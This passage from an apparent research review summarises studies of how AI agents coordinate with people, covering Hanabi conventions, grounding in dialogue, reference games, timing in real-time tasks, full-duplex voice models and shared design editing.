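
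Of the three AI partners, Outer gives hints that tell the person something they don't know, Intentional chooses each hint to prompt a particular action, and Full also interprets the person's hints as signals to play or discard.

| AI partner | Predicted failures | People's actual failures | Gap in points | Failures when people played right after a hint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 | 30.8% |
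| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 | 8.3% |
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 | 7.6% |

People took similar literal risks with all three agents but failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possible cards across the whole hand than the other agents' hints did, but only 44 per cent of the cards they pointed to were playable, compared with 57 per cent for Full and 59 per cent for Intentional. A person who took an Outer hint to mean "play this" would often have been wrong.

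The researchers chose the AI partner at random for each game, so this comparison is more reliable than the one between human and AI pairs. Each of the 22 people who played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full. The difference between Full and Intentional is less certain, because its direction depends on the weight given to each player. Two people made 53 per cent of the human plays in these games, but giving everyone equal weight reduces the overall gap only from 16.4 to 14.6 points.

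People seem to have brought expectations from human play that their AI partners didn't meet. When human pairs played cards that no hint had pointed to, 22 per cent of the plays failed, compared with a literal prediction of 69 per cent. With an AI partner, 84 per cent of such plays failed, more than the predicted 72 per cent. People may have failed more often with AI because they saw a message in the partner's hints or silence when there was none.

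A positive gap doesn't prove that the partners share a convention. A simulated player that plays whatever card the hint points to reached a gap of 15.5 points with a partner that hints at playable cards. The measure doesn't distinguish among a player that understands the partner's purpose, one that follows a fixed rule that happens to suit the partner, and one that has learned to exploit the partner's habits.

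A larger gap doesn't mean better play either. On its own plays, Full had a gap of 16.9 points and failed 15.4 per cent of the time, while Intentional and Outer had gaps of zero and almost never failed, because they took almost no risks. A gap near zero doesn't prove that the partner's choices were uninformative, since positive and negative gaps in different situations can cancel out. The hanab.live records also can't rule out chat or other outside information, and the three collections differ in players and websites as well as in who was paired with whom.

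Fukushima and colleagues cite two earlier studies of what people thought of their partners. In Liang and colleagues' 2019 study, 41 per cent of people paired with an agent that used implied meanings thought it was human, compared with 24 per cent of those paired with a simpler agent. Siu and colleagues found in 2021 that people preferred rule-based agents to learned ones, even though the scores were similar.

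### A ladder of interpretation

Off-Belief Learning is a training method that controls how much an agent infers from its partner's moves. Self-play trains agents on the assumption that the same policy produced the past moves and will produce the future ones, which is how private codes develop. Off-Belief Learning separates the assumption about past moves from the one about future moves.

At level 1, the agent interprets past moves as if the players had chosen them at random. From a hint that a card is green, it learns little more than the card's colour, because a random partner wouldn't have chosen the hint for being useful. But the agent assumes that from now on both players will follow the policy it is learning. It still gives useful hints because it expects its partner to act on the facts in them.

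If $h$ is everything the player has observed, the value of the position is

$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim B_{\pi_0}(h)}\left[V^{\pi_1}(s)\right].$$

$B_{\pi_0}(h)$ gives the probability of each possible hidden state $s$ if everyone has so far followed $\pi_0$, here the random policy. $V^{\pi_1}(s)$ is the number of points the pair can expect from that state if both follow the new policy, $\pi_1$, from then on. During training, a separate network generates a hand that fits this belief. The program simulates the partner's reply as if the player held that hand, and the agent learns from the simulated result.

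Level 2 repeats the training, but the agent now interprets past moves as if a level-1 player had made them. Such a player tends to point out useful cards, so a level-2 agent can infer that a hinted card is probably useful. If its partner avoids a move that looks good, the agent can infer that the partner knows a reason not to make it. A level-3 agent interprets moves as if a level-2 player had made them, and so on.

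Cui and colleagues' k-level reasoning also builds one policy on another, but it trains each policy for a partner that keeps playing at the level below. The first learned policy is therefore suited to a partner that will keep moving at random, so it gains nothing by informing that partner. In the pet game, that agent leaves at once for 1 point, while the level-1 agent from Off-Belief Learning removes the barrier and earns 5.

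Hu and colleagues prove that each level has only one solution for a given starting policy. Separate training runs should therefore agree, and designers don't have to list the game's symmetries as they do for Other-Play. The proof covers only turn-based games. In the two-button game, where both players press at the same time, the method could still settle on either button.

The table combines the Hanabi scores that Hu and colleagues reported with the convention gaps that Fukushima and colleagues measured in self-play. The clone stands in for a human.

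| Level | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap in points | Cross-play score | Score with the clone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.57 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.40 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.91 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.88 | 23.76 | 16.76 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.68 | not reported | not reported |

Higher-level agents play cards that look riskier if hints are read literally, yet they fail less often than level-1 agents. The gap for level-1 agents is small but not zero, probably because they still choose hints for their usefulness, which breaks the second condition.

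Near-literal play at level 1 scores surprisingly well, with almost 21 of the 25 possible points. Most of the improvement at higher levels comes from moving from level 1 to level 2. Other-Play agents scored 21.77 in cross-play, better than level 1, but only 8.55 with the clone.

### Conventions that the ladder misses

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, broke the gap down by situation. At level 5, about three quarters of it comes from the agent playing a card immediately after a colour hint that points to it. Based on the colour alone, 41.1 per cent of these plays would be expected to fail, but only 0.8 per cent do. To a first approximation, the agents have learned that a colour hint means "play this". Human pairs on hanab.live have almost the same gap in this situation, 40.9 percentage points compared with the agents' 40.3.

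The biggest difference between people and agents is in *indirect reference*, where a hint about one card tells the player to play another. Suppose no stack has got beyond 1 and a player learns that one of their cards is a 3. The 3 can't be played yet, so the hint may mean that the missing 2 is in a position the players have agreed on. The hanab.live community teaches a convention of this kind, called the finesse.

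When people played a card after a colour hint about a different card, the gap was 61.3 points. For level 5 agents it was 13.7 points, and they rarely made such plays. In the clearest cases, where no hint had ever pointed to the card people played, the literal prediction was that 69.6 per cent of plays would fail, but only 5.7 per cent did.

Adding more levels might not close this difference. Each level interprets a hint through the policy below it, so if the lower levels never use a hint about one card to convey something about another, nothing leads the next level to read it that way. Fukushima and Puphal offer this as one interpretation. Skill alone doesn't explain the difference, since Level 5 averages 24.16 points with a copy of itself, while the human pairs averaged 18.52.

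The agents appear to learn something from silence. When level-1 agents play their newest card without any hint about it, their success rate is 13.9 points below the literal prediction. In the same rare situation, level-5 agents' success rate is 23.5 points above it. A level-5 agent may be treating the lack of a warning as evidence that the card is safe.

Fukushima and Puphal also stopped the level-5 agents from playing a card immediately after receiving a colour hint about it. The average score fell by about two points, but the agents made many of the blocked plays a turn later because they still treated the hint as a reason to play the card. When the researchers banned plays of cards known only by colour, the score fell by almost six points.

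Conventions can also substitute for one another. Blocking the eight situations that contributed most to the gap, one at a time, lowered the score by a total of 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together lowered it by 1.84. A test that removes one signal at a time can therefore underestimate how much a pair relies on signals.

### Imitations of human players

Tests with people are slow and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built human proxies, models that stand in for people, which any researcher can use as Hanabi partners. They describe the work in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They first trained models to imitate 101,096 two-player games from hanab.live. When these imitators played with copies of themselves, they scored zero in 11 to 18 per cent of games because they handled unfamiliar positions badly. The researchers then added self-play with a penalty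 for departing from the imitated style. This reduced zero scores to 0.1 per cent of games or less. The resulting proxies still predicted 63 per cent of people's moves correctly, three to eight percentage points less than the imitators.

A research team registers an agent, which plays 1,000 games with the proxies over the internet. The team can't download the proxies, but it can train its agent on 1,858 of the recorded two-player games.

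The level-4 agent from Off-Belief Learning did best, averaging 21.04 points without using any of those games. An agent trained to play with an imitator, as in Carroll and colleagues' method, averaged 19.41. FCP averaged 14.01 and Other-Play 13.91. DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training for Hanabi, averaged 5.43, or 9.91 when its instructions described the community's conventions. Even then, at least half its games ended with zero points. The researchers ran only 100 games with this model, and newer language models might do much better.

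These scores measure how well agents play with proxies trained on one community's games, and Dizdarević and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. Fukushima and Puphal found that clones of human players kept the common conventions but lost the ones that only people used. If the Challenge's proxies have lost them too, an agent could get the highest score without being able to interpret a finesse.

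### How partners know they have been understood

Partners who can use free language can explain what they mean, but the speaker still has to find out whether the other person understood. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes a recorded conversation in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers "no". Alan had asked the whole question, but he couldn't treat it as understood until Barbara had checked it.

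Clark and Brennan call this process *grounding*. One person presents something, and the other gives evidence of having understood it. The partners need to understand each other well enough for their current purpose, and small talk may require much less understanding than a call to directory enquiries.

People usually look for positive evidence that they have been understood and don't rely on the absence of complaints. This can be an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", a relevant reply, or continued attention. Partners also try to minimise their combined effort. A speaker may therefore offer a rough description in a questioning tone, such as "the person ice skating that has two arms?", and let the listener confirm or improve it. A longer, more polished description might take more work overall.

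A fluent and relevant reply is usually good evidence that a person has understood, but it is weaker evidence that a language model has, because the model can produce a plausible reply without checking what the user meant. In the conversation logs analysed in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), language models initiated grounding, the work of establishing mutual understanding, much less often than people did, and early grounding failures predicted later trouble.

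Clarifying questions are one remedy, but *Is That Clear?* (2026) warns that they can make users feel understood without making the next answer correct. These users may then check the answer less carefully. An agent may also lose what it and the user agreed when it compresses a conversation into memory, even if it keeps facts about the user. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) studies whether such agreements still guide the agent in later sessions.

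### Describing baskets and figures

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested grounding with pictures of baskets that have no obvious names. A director described 12 baskets in order, and a matcher had to find them among 16 and put them in the same order. The two could exchange unlimited text messages, and each pair played four rounds with the same baskets. The researchers studied 89 pairs, with a person or GPT-5.2 in each role.

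Pairs of people started at about 80 per cent accuracy and passed 90 per cent by the fourth round, using fewer words each time. One pair needed only "scary rodent" to identify a basket they had previously discussed at length. The matchers usually replied with something like "got it".

When GPT-5.2 directed and a person matched, accuracy started at 85 per cent and fell by an average of 15 percentage points a round. The model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, and it kept adding new words to descriptions that had already worked. Some people asked it clarifying questions and then gave up. When a person directed and GPT-5.2 matched, accuracy started lower than in any other condition and didn't improve, and the pairs needed far more words and turns. The model often repeated a whole description to confirm it, even when there was no reason for doubt.

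Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study with abstract figures made of simple shapes, reported in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*. Over 50 rounds, partners took turns describing a figure for the other to pick out of ten. They couldn't discuss the descriptions, but both learned the result after each choice. Human pairs improved from 81 to 93 per cent accuracy and cut their descriptions from 20 words to six. Pairs of GPT-5 agents improved from 56 to 99 per cent but still used about 56 words per description. Mixed pairs started at 54 per cent and reached only about 70.

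People mostly compared the figures to things, such as a leaping dancer, while GPT-5 relied much more on geometry. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told the model to use analogies and shorten its descriptions over time. Its messages became about as short as people's, and accuracy improved slightly, but mixed pairs still did much worse than human pairs. Message style therefore explains only part of the problem. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners also need similar ways of interpreting what they see, which two copies of a model have from the start.

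Copies of an agent may not need to learn about each other to succeed together. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) distinguishes a convention that a whole community shares from a "pact", a way of referring to something that one pair has worked out together. It reports that AI pairs can succeed without forming pacts. Both agents might favour the same descriptions because of the task and their earlier training.

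In the two studies with people, AI pairs got worse over time with the baskets but better with the figures. Besides the task, one difference is that Zeng and colleagues turned GPT-5.2's reasoning off to keep the conversation quick, while Jones and colleagues let GPT-5 reason a little. In a few extra basket games between two AI agents with reasoning on, last-round accuracy was 92 to 100 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in the main experiment. Reasoning may therefore prevent some mistakes, such as losing track of the order. But Jones and colleagues' mixed pairs did poorly even with some reasoning, and neither study tried a high reasoning setting with human partners.

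Training may help more than instructions. Jones and colleagues describe work by Vaduguru and colleagues, who rewarded a model for being understood and keeping its messages short. The model then formed conventions that human listeners could use, though only the model spoke in that test. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) uses the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as the speaker in games of this kind.

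### Two halves of a maze

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested how well 32 language models cooperate, using only pairs of AI agents. Each agent sees a six-by-six maze with about half the squares hidden, and the two partial maps together show the whole maze. The agents talk freely and must agree on every move. If the shortest route has $a$ steps and the agents stop with $b$ steps to go, they score $(a-b)/a$, so reaching the goal earns 1 and getting halfway earns 0.5.

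Each model first solved mazes alone, once with the full map and once with both partial maps. This separates the difficulty of combining two maps from the difficulty of working with a partner. Nearly all the models then did reliably worse when they cooperated with a copy of themselves.

In one failed game, one copy of Grok 3 wrote coordinates with the row first and the other wrote them with the column first, so (1, 2) meant a different square to each. Agreeing on the start at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5) didn't expose the mistake, because those coordinates are the same in either order. One agent wrongly changed its map to match its partner's, and both continued with an incorrect map of the maze.

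The opening message made a considerable difference. OpenAI's o3 typically began by defining its coordinates, listing what it could see and asking for the missing squares. The weaker GPT-4.1 mini tended to suggest a move without defining a coordinate system. Together they averaged 0.77 when o3 started and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini started. When GPT-4.1 mini started, o3 partly copied its looser style. When each model was paired with a copy of itself, o3 averaged 0.88 and GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.39.

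Davidson and colleagues turned this into a remedy called relay inference, in which a stronger model begins the conversation and a weaker one takes over. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weaker agents that then finished the maze together. o3 had seen only half the map by then, so it couldn't have given them the solution. Bringing o3 in later to rescue a conversation helped less, and the benefit shrank the longer the weaker models had been talking.

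Davidson and colleagues think these results matter for human-agent work too, since people usually speak first, but they didn't test this. In the basket study, accuracy fell fastest when GPT-5.2 directed and a person followed, which is a reason not to put the model in charge of the whole exchange. A smaller change would be to ask whichever partner speaks first to define the terms. In the maze, one sentence saying that the row comes first would have prevented the mix-up.

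## Acting at the same time as a partner

In the maze, the agents could take as long as they liked over each message because nothing moved until they agreed. In a kitchen, work continues while a cook decides what to do, so the right action can come too late, such as bringing a plate just after the other cook has served the soup. If a cook sets off before their partner has settled on a job, both may fetch plates. Acting very fast can also cause trouble, because the partner may not see what is happening in time to adjust.

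The cooperative Markov game hides these problems by assuming that both policies have a move ready at every step. An agent that needs $d$ steps to choose a move is really acting on an old state:

$$a_t^c \sim \pi_c(\cdot \mid s_{t-d}).$$

If a cooking game runs at ten steps a second and a language model takes three seconds to choose an action, the model acts on information that is 30 steps old. Soup takes 20 steps to cook, so a pot could start and finish cooking while the model is choosing.

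Researchers sometimes remove this difficulty from their experiments. The game in *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) moves on only after every person and agent has submitted an action, so agents can't gain an advantage just by being fast. But this design can't show whether people and agents could keep up with each other.

### When timing is the only signal

*Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, 2026) used a two-player version of *The Mind*, a card game that depends almost entirely on timing. The cards are numbered from 1 to 100, and players see only their own. Together they have to play all their cards in ascending order, without turns, words or gestures, so each player plays a card when they think it is the lowest one left.

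One workable strategy is to wait in proportion to the gap between the last card played and one's own lowest card. Suppose the last card was 20, the person holds 30 and the agent holds 50. If both wait half a second per number, the person plays after 5 seconds, before the agent's 15-second wait ends. If the agent waits only a tenth of a second per number, it plays the 50 after 3 seconds, before the person has played the 30.

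A Bayesian player also treats the partner's silence as evidence. Suppose the agent with the 50 thinks its partner is equally likely to hold 30 or 80. The chance that the partner stays silent for seven seconds is 14 per cent if it holds the 30 and 95 per cent if it holds the 80 (the numbers are invented). After seven seconds of silence, the probability that the agent has the lower card is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.14), or 0.87. The Bayesian players in the study play once this probability reaches 0.85, so the agent could play the 50 in about half the time that counting would take.

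Yang and colleagues had 150 people play with rule-based partners, some of which used these strategies. They also tested three computer-use agents, which see screenshots and operate the same web page people used. These agents played as accurately as people but took much longer. Some language models that received the elapsed time as text were faster and more accurate than people, but their clock was simulated and didn't count the time they spent computing.

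People also improved more than GPT-6 Astra during a game. With Bayesian partners that adjusted their tempo, people played too early 14.6 per cent of the time in the first third of their cards and 10.7 per cent in the last third. With similar partners that used the counting strategy, the rate fell from 18.8 to 12.6 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's error rate fell from 10.0 to 7.2 per cent with the Bayesian partners and hardly changed with the counting partners, though it started with fewer errors and had less room to improve.

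When Yang and colleagues asked the language models for a decision every quarter of a second instead of every second, many of the models changed how long they waited. The researchers suspect that the models were responding to the number of requests rather than the time elapsed.

### Reasoning about a world that has moved on

An ordinary language model reads its input, then generates its reasoning and reply piece by piece. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* (2026) describes the model's perception as frozen while it generates, because it receives no new information until it finishes or someone interrupts it.

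Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, measured how much this hurts performance in Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses lanes of traffic. They counted time in tokens, the small pieces of text a language model produces. The cars moved each time the agent had produced a set number of tokens, whether or not it had chosen a move.

The table gives the results at the fastest setting, where the cars moved every 50 tokens. The task was a return trip across the road, which the agents hadn't practised.

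| How the agent trained | Lost through a wrong move | Lost by not moving in time | Won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In a game that waited for it | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| With a fixed limit on reasoning per move | 75.8% | 0.0% | 24.2% |
| In real time, with new observations during reasoning | 11.7% | 19.0% | 69.3% |

The first agent never made a wrong move, but it never won. The second always moved in time, but often before it had reasoned enough. The third trained in a game that kept running while it reasoned, and the program added the cars' new positions to its reasoning as they moved. The researchers started training with the game running slowly and gradually sped it up. In Snake, the other game they used, training at full speed from the start gave much worse results at the faster settings.

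When an agent shares a kitchen with a person, standing still to think may change what the person does next, because the person reacts to the agent. Frogger and Snake have no partner, and the cars in Frogger don't react to the frog.

### The same agent at two speeds

Reinforcement-learning agents have the opposite problem, because they can choose a move on every frame of a game. *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task* (Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) tested whether this speed makes them worse partners.

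Researchers trained one Overcooked policy by self-play for five million steps and used it in two studies. In the first, the agent acted on every frame. In the second, it waited between actions for intervals drawn from recordings of human pairs.

The researchers recruited 436 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They excluded people with incomplete data and those who hadn't done the basic cooking tasks, which left 62 human pairs, 91 people who had played with the fast agent, and 85 who had played with the slowed one. Each team played 20 games, and participants earned three dollars plus 20 cents for every soup their team delivered. The researchers also paired the agent with a copy of itself at each speed.

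They divided the average number of soups that human-agent teams delivered by the average for the better same-kind team, meaning either human pairs or agent pairs:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{X_{\text{human-agent}}}{\max(X_{\text{human pair}}, X_{\text{agent pair}})}.$$

A value above 1 would mean that the mixed team had an advantage. It wouldn't show synergy, because nobody played alone.

| | Agent at machine speed | Agent at human speed |
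| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio to the best same-kind team | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Best same-kind team | Agent pairs | Human and agent pairs about equal |
| Division of work | The person did more of every job | The agent did more with onions, the person more with plating and delivery |

Human-agent teams delivered fewer soups than all-human or all-agent teams at both speeds, but slowing the agent led to clearer roles. It also made the workload more even, according to a separate measure that rose from 1.27 to 1.39.

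The ratio could rise from 0.13 to 0.75 without a large gain in soup because the team in the denominator also changed. Slowing the agent removed the advantage agent pairs had over human pairs. If fast agent pairs had delivered six times as many soups as human pairs, for example, a ratio of 0.13 would mean that human-agent teams delivered 78 per cent as many soups as human pairs, about the same as with the slowed agent. Roessling and colleagues write that matching the speeds didn't improve overall team performance.

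They also point out that the policy had trained only with partners that made decisions as often as it did. A person who stood still for many frames between moves was therefore unlike any partner in its training. This might explain why people ended up doing most of the work even though the agent could act much faster. If so, a policy trained with slower partners might work well at full speed. Roessling and colleagues recommend training with partners of many speeds to find out. The slowed agent's self-play conventions may also have held it back, even at the right pace.

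### Training partners with human reaction times

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) gives artificial training partners some of the delays that people have. In its two-player game, the agent controls a spacecraft's main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters, so neither can land it alone.

On average, a training partner takes 80 to 110 milliseconds to perceive and decide, another 60 to 80 to press a control, and 120 to 150 to recover before its next action. It also fails to notice small changes in speed and tilt. The delays vary between partners and from moment to moment.

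The researchers compared these partners with 20 people, all playing alone. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, the delayed partners 1.62 times and ordinary agents 6.12 times. The imitation is still rough, since people took 286 milliseconds on average to correct a tilt and the delayed partners took only 131.

Every agent in the study did worst with the delayed partners, including the one that had trained with such partners. With partners trained by unfamiliar methods, that agent did about as well as FCP. A planned study with 100 people should show whether training with delayed partners helps agents work with people.

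Matching a person's pace may not be enough for an agent to coordinate well with them. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), the agent acted about as often as a human partner would, but people working with it made many more control movements than people in all-human teams, and their teams performed worse. The paper suggests that they were trying to compensate for what they saw as the agent's shortcomings.

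### Listening while speaking

Timing matters in conversation too, where partners interrupt, hesitate and respond before the other has finished. Voice systems have often relied on a separate component that guesses from a silence when the person has stopped talking. The interaction models that Thinking Machines Lab announced in May 2026 handle this inside the model, by dividing time into slices of 200 milliseconds called *micro-turns*. They work like this:

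1. The model takes in the sound, video and text from the latest slice.
2. It produces a short piece of speech or text, or stays silent.
3. It takes in the next slice, including anything the person said or did while it was speaking.

A ten-second answer takes 50 slices, and the person can redirect the model during any of them. If they frown at the screen or say "no, the other one", the model can change what it is saying.

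Two hundred milliseconds is too short for long reasoning, so the system has a second model in the background. If someone asks for a hotel near the station, the fast model passes the search to the background model and keeps talking and listening. Meanwhile, the person may add that they need a lift. Both models share the conversation, and when the background model returns a result, the fast model brings it up at a suitable moment.

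*Built-In Conversational Interactivity* (2026) reports the lab's test results for its first such model, TML-Interaction-Small, alongside those of two competitors. The competitors used minimal reasoning in the delay test and their highest reasoning settings in the other two tests.

| Test | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-Realtime-2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay before replying | 0.40 s | 1.18 s | 0.57 s |
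| Handling interruptions, interjections and background speech | 77.8 | 47.8 | 45.5 |
| Reasoning and following instructions in spoken dialogue | 43.4% | 48.5% | 36.1% |

The first two tests measure responsiveness, so a model could do very well on both without helping anyone finish a task sooner or better. A week after introducing the model, Thinking Machines Lab offered to fund independent tests of real-time interaction in real use (*Announcing Interactivity Research Grants*, 2026).

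A system is *full-duplex* if it can send and receive at the same time, like a telephone but unlike a walkie-talkie. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* traces full-duplex spoken language models back to Moshi. The research lab Kyutai released Moshi in 2024 and described it as the first such model to work in real time. Nvidia later built its PersonaPlex model on Moshi.

OpenAI brought the approach to ChatGPT in July 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains that the original ChatGPT voice feature used three models in a row, one to transcribe speech, one to write a reply and one to read it aloud. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, combined these steps but still waited for silence before replying, so it could mistake a pause for the end of a turn. GPT-Live decides many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool. Like the Thinking Machines system, it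 passes harder questions to another model, which at launch was GPT-5.5.

Human raters preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7 per cent of the time in conversations of five to ten minutes. A version for developers followed in September, which OpenAI described in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). It can work with GPT-6 Astra in the background, and it scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on a test of full-duplex conversation. The version in ChatGPT launched without video or screen sharing, so it could follow what a person said about a shared task but couldn't watch them do it.

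### Quick reactions and slower plans

Some agents for real-time games also combine a fast part with a slow one. Their designers often cite dual-process theory, which distinguishes people's fast, automatic thinking from their slow, deliberate thinking.

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgileThinker, which runs two language models in parallel. One plans ahead for as long as it needs, working from a state that may already be out of date. Towards the end of each game step, the other reads the latest state and the planner's unfinished reasoning, then picks a move.

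The researchers tested AgileThinker in two solo games and in Overcooked with a scripted partner, scoring each game from 0 to 1. As the games got harder, AgileThinker's average score fell from 0.88 to 0.50, while the score of a quick model alone fell from 0.89 to 0.15. As the time per step got shorter, AgileThinker's average score fell from 0.90 to 0.58, while the score of a planning model alone fell from 0.92 to 0.05.

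Schneider and colleagues object that such systems fix the balance between thinking and acting in advance, when an agent should be able to think longer whenever it is safe. Their agent clearly outperformed AgileThinker in Frogger and Snake. But their version of AgileThinker used a model trained in games that paused while it thought, so the result is stronger evidence for training in real time than against using two models.

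Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, tested a two-part agent, DPT-Agent, with people in a harder version of Overcooked, where players make burgers, beef can burn and orders expire. The fast part is a finite-state machine, a set of rules that gives the next job for each situation, and it always has an action ready. Meanwhile, a language model infers the person's habits and plans, reviews how the game is going and writes code that changes some of the rules.

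Sixty-eight students provided usable data, 36 on one map and 32 on the other. Each played two games of about two minutes with each of four agents, all of which used GPT-4o mini. These are the average scores, with standard errors in brackets:

| Agent | First map | Second map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct | 99.0 (9.9) | 115.0 (9.3) |
| Reflexion | 97.8 (7.2) | 119.7 (10.5) |
| DPT-Agent without the model of the person | 103.2 (7.1) | 152.0 (8.1) |
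| DPT-Agent | 111.5 (5.4) | 160.6 (8.0) |

ReAct and Reflexion are established methods for making a language model reason about its actions. The researchers gave them the same kind of fast state machine as DPT-Agent, so the comparison is between kinds of slow thinking. DPT-Agent's lead on the second map is large. Inferring the person's plans added only about eight points on each map, roughly the size of the standard errors, and on the second map people preferred the agent that didn't infer their plans.

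An earlier test without people shows the value of the fast part more clearly. Every language model that had to choose its own actions in real time scored lower than the state machine alone. Much newer models might do better, but they would still have to act quickly enough to keep the beef from burning.

### Speed and time to think

A slow agent can frustrate its partner as well as lose points. Thinking Machines Lab quotes another developer's report that some users found a new model too slow for hands-on work and got less value from it when they used it that way. The model's programming ability was more apparent when it worked alone for long periods. Delays can therefore push people to hand over the whole task instead of working alongside the agent.

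A fast agent can leave people too little time to judge for themselves. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), people's accuracy averaged 87.1 per cent when an AI gave instant, truthful guidance, but fell to 50.2 per cent when the instant guidance was false and the workload was high. The paper argues that accuracy fell because the advice arrived before people could deliberate. That is plausible, but false advice could mislead people at any speed, and the study's slower AI was also designed to be more accurate, so the effect of speed is hard to isolate.

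An agent can avoid much of the conflict by perceiving quickly but not always acting quickly. In the September announcement, OpenAI reports that Speak, which has an AI language tutor, found GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80 per cent less than earlier turn-based systems and gave them more time to think. A model that listens continuously can use more than the length of a silence to judge whether someone has finished. In the kitchen, an agent could likewise step out of a person's way at once but wait a moment before taking over a job the person may be about to start.

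An agent's pauses can mislead its partner. In the card game The Mind, players infer from a long wait that a partner probably holds a high card. If a computer-use agent is slow only because it is still processing a screenshot, its partner may wrongly infer that it holds a high card and play too early. An agent that needs time should show why it is waiting, as people do when they say "hang on".

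## Dividing the work as the task changes

Suppose a designer asks an agent to build a web page in a shared Figma file. While the agent works on the banner at the top, the designer decides to write the price list herself. She then makes one of the agent's buttons smaller because it looks too heavy. The agent should now leave the price list to her, and it has to work out whether she wants all the buttons smaller or just that one. If it has already started its own price list, one of them has to sort out the duplicate. Unlike in Overcooked, where the jobs stay the same throughout a game, the partners here keep finding out what needs doing, so they also have to keep deciding who does it.

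### Editing a page while the agent works

Son and colleagues ran two studies of this kind of work. In the first, ten professional designers each made one section of a page and then a whole page with an agent. They gave it spoken instructions and clicked on elements to show what they meant. The agent chose from 38 Figma operations, such as creating a rectangle, and carried them out on the canvas. It then compared the canvas before and after to check whether it had completed its plan, and repeated this cycle up to ten times. A small character on the canvas showed where the agent was working.

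All ten designers could anticipate what the agent would do next because they could see each step. One saw the style of the banner taking shape and started collecting reference images for the next section. Others realised early that the agent had misunderstood them, or that their own instructions had been unclear.

However, the agent didn't record who made each change. If a designer moved a heading during a cycle, the agent could mistake the move for a fault in its own work and undo it. Designers who ran into this kind of problem stopped intervening while the agent was working and saved their ideas for the interview afterwards. Six also said that experience with other agents had made them wary of interrupting.

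For the second study, the researchers built an agent called CLEO, which keeps track of the person's edits in three ways:

- Before it starts, it checks what the person changed while it was idle.
- During the work, it keeps separate summaries of the person's changes and its own.
- It revises its plan only if the person's changes conflict with the plan or suggest a new direction.

In the example above, CLEO should remove the price list from its plan but ignore an unrelated sketch in the corner. The person can also stop CLEO at any time, or give it a new instruction that takes effect in the next cycle.

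Twelve designers each did two tasks with CLEO. The next day, they watched recordings of their sessions and explained what they had been doing. The researchers divided the sessions into 255 turns, each covering everything the agent did in response to one request.

| What the designer did while the agent worked | Share of turns |
| --- | --- |
| Watched | 70.20% |
| Left the agent alone and did something else | 69.41% |
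| Worked on or with the agent's unfinished output ("concurrent" work) | 33.73% |
| Gave a new instruction | 26.67% |
| Stopped the agent | 7.06% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because designers often did several of these things in one turn. In 29.8 per cent of turns, they left the agent alone throughout.

Concurrent work took five forms. Designers edited the same element as the agent, did a task still on its list, or changed one element to demonstrate what they wanted. They also copied parts of its unfinished work to use elsewhere, or duplicated the whole design to develop separately. The study doesn't report a separate share for each form, so the 33.73 per cent doesn't show how often both partners edited the same element at once. That matters because copying a button requires much less coordination than editing it together. The figure may also leave out turns in which the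 designer was working on another part of the same page.

### Why designers stepped in

The researchers found six triggers that led designers to stop watching and do something.

| Trigger | Share of turns | What designers did next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's work wasn't good enough | 15.29% | Worked concurrently, gave an instruction or stopped the agent |
| They thought of a new job for the agent | 15.29% | Gave an instruction or stopped the agent |
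| They wanted to see or use a result sooner | 14.51% | Worked concurrently |
| The agent had interpreted the task differently | 10.59% | Worked concurrently, gave an instruction or stopped the agent |
| The work had reached the stage of fine detail | 9.80% | Worked concurrently |
| The unfinished work gave them an idea | 4.31% | Worked concurrently |

More capable agents should make fewer mistakes, which would remove some of these reasons to step in. But designers also stepped in because they learned something about what they wanted from seeing the unfinished page. Son and colleagues expect this to continue as agents improve, unless an agent finishes so quickly that there is nothing to watch.

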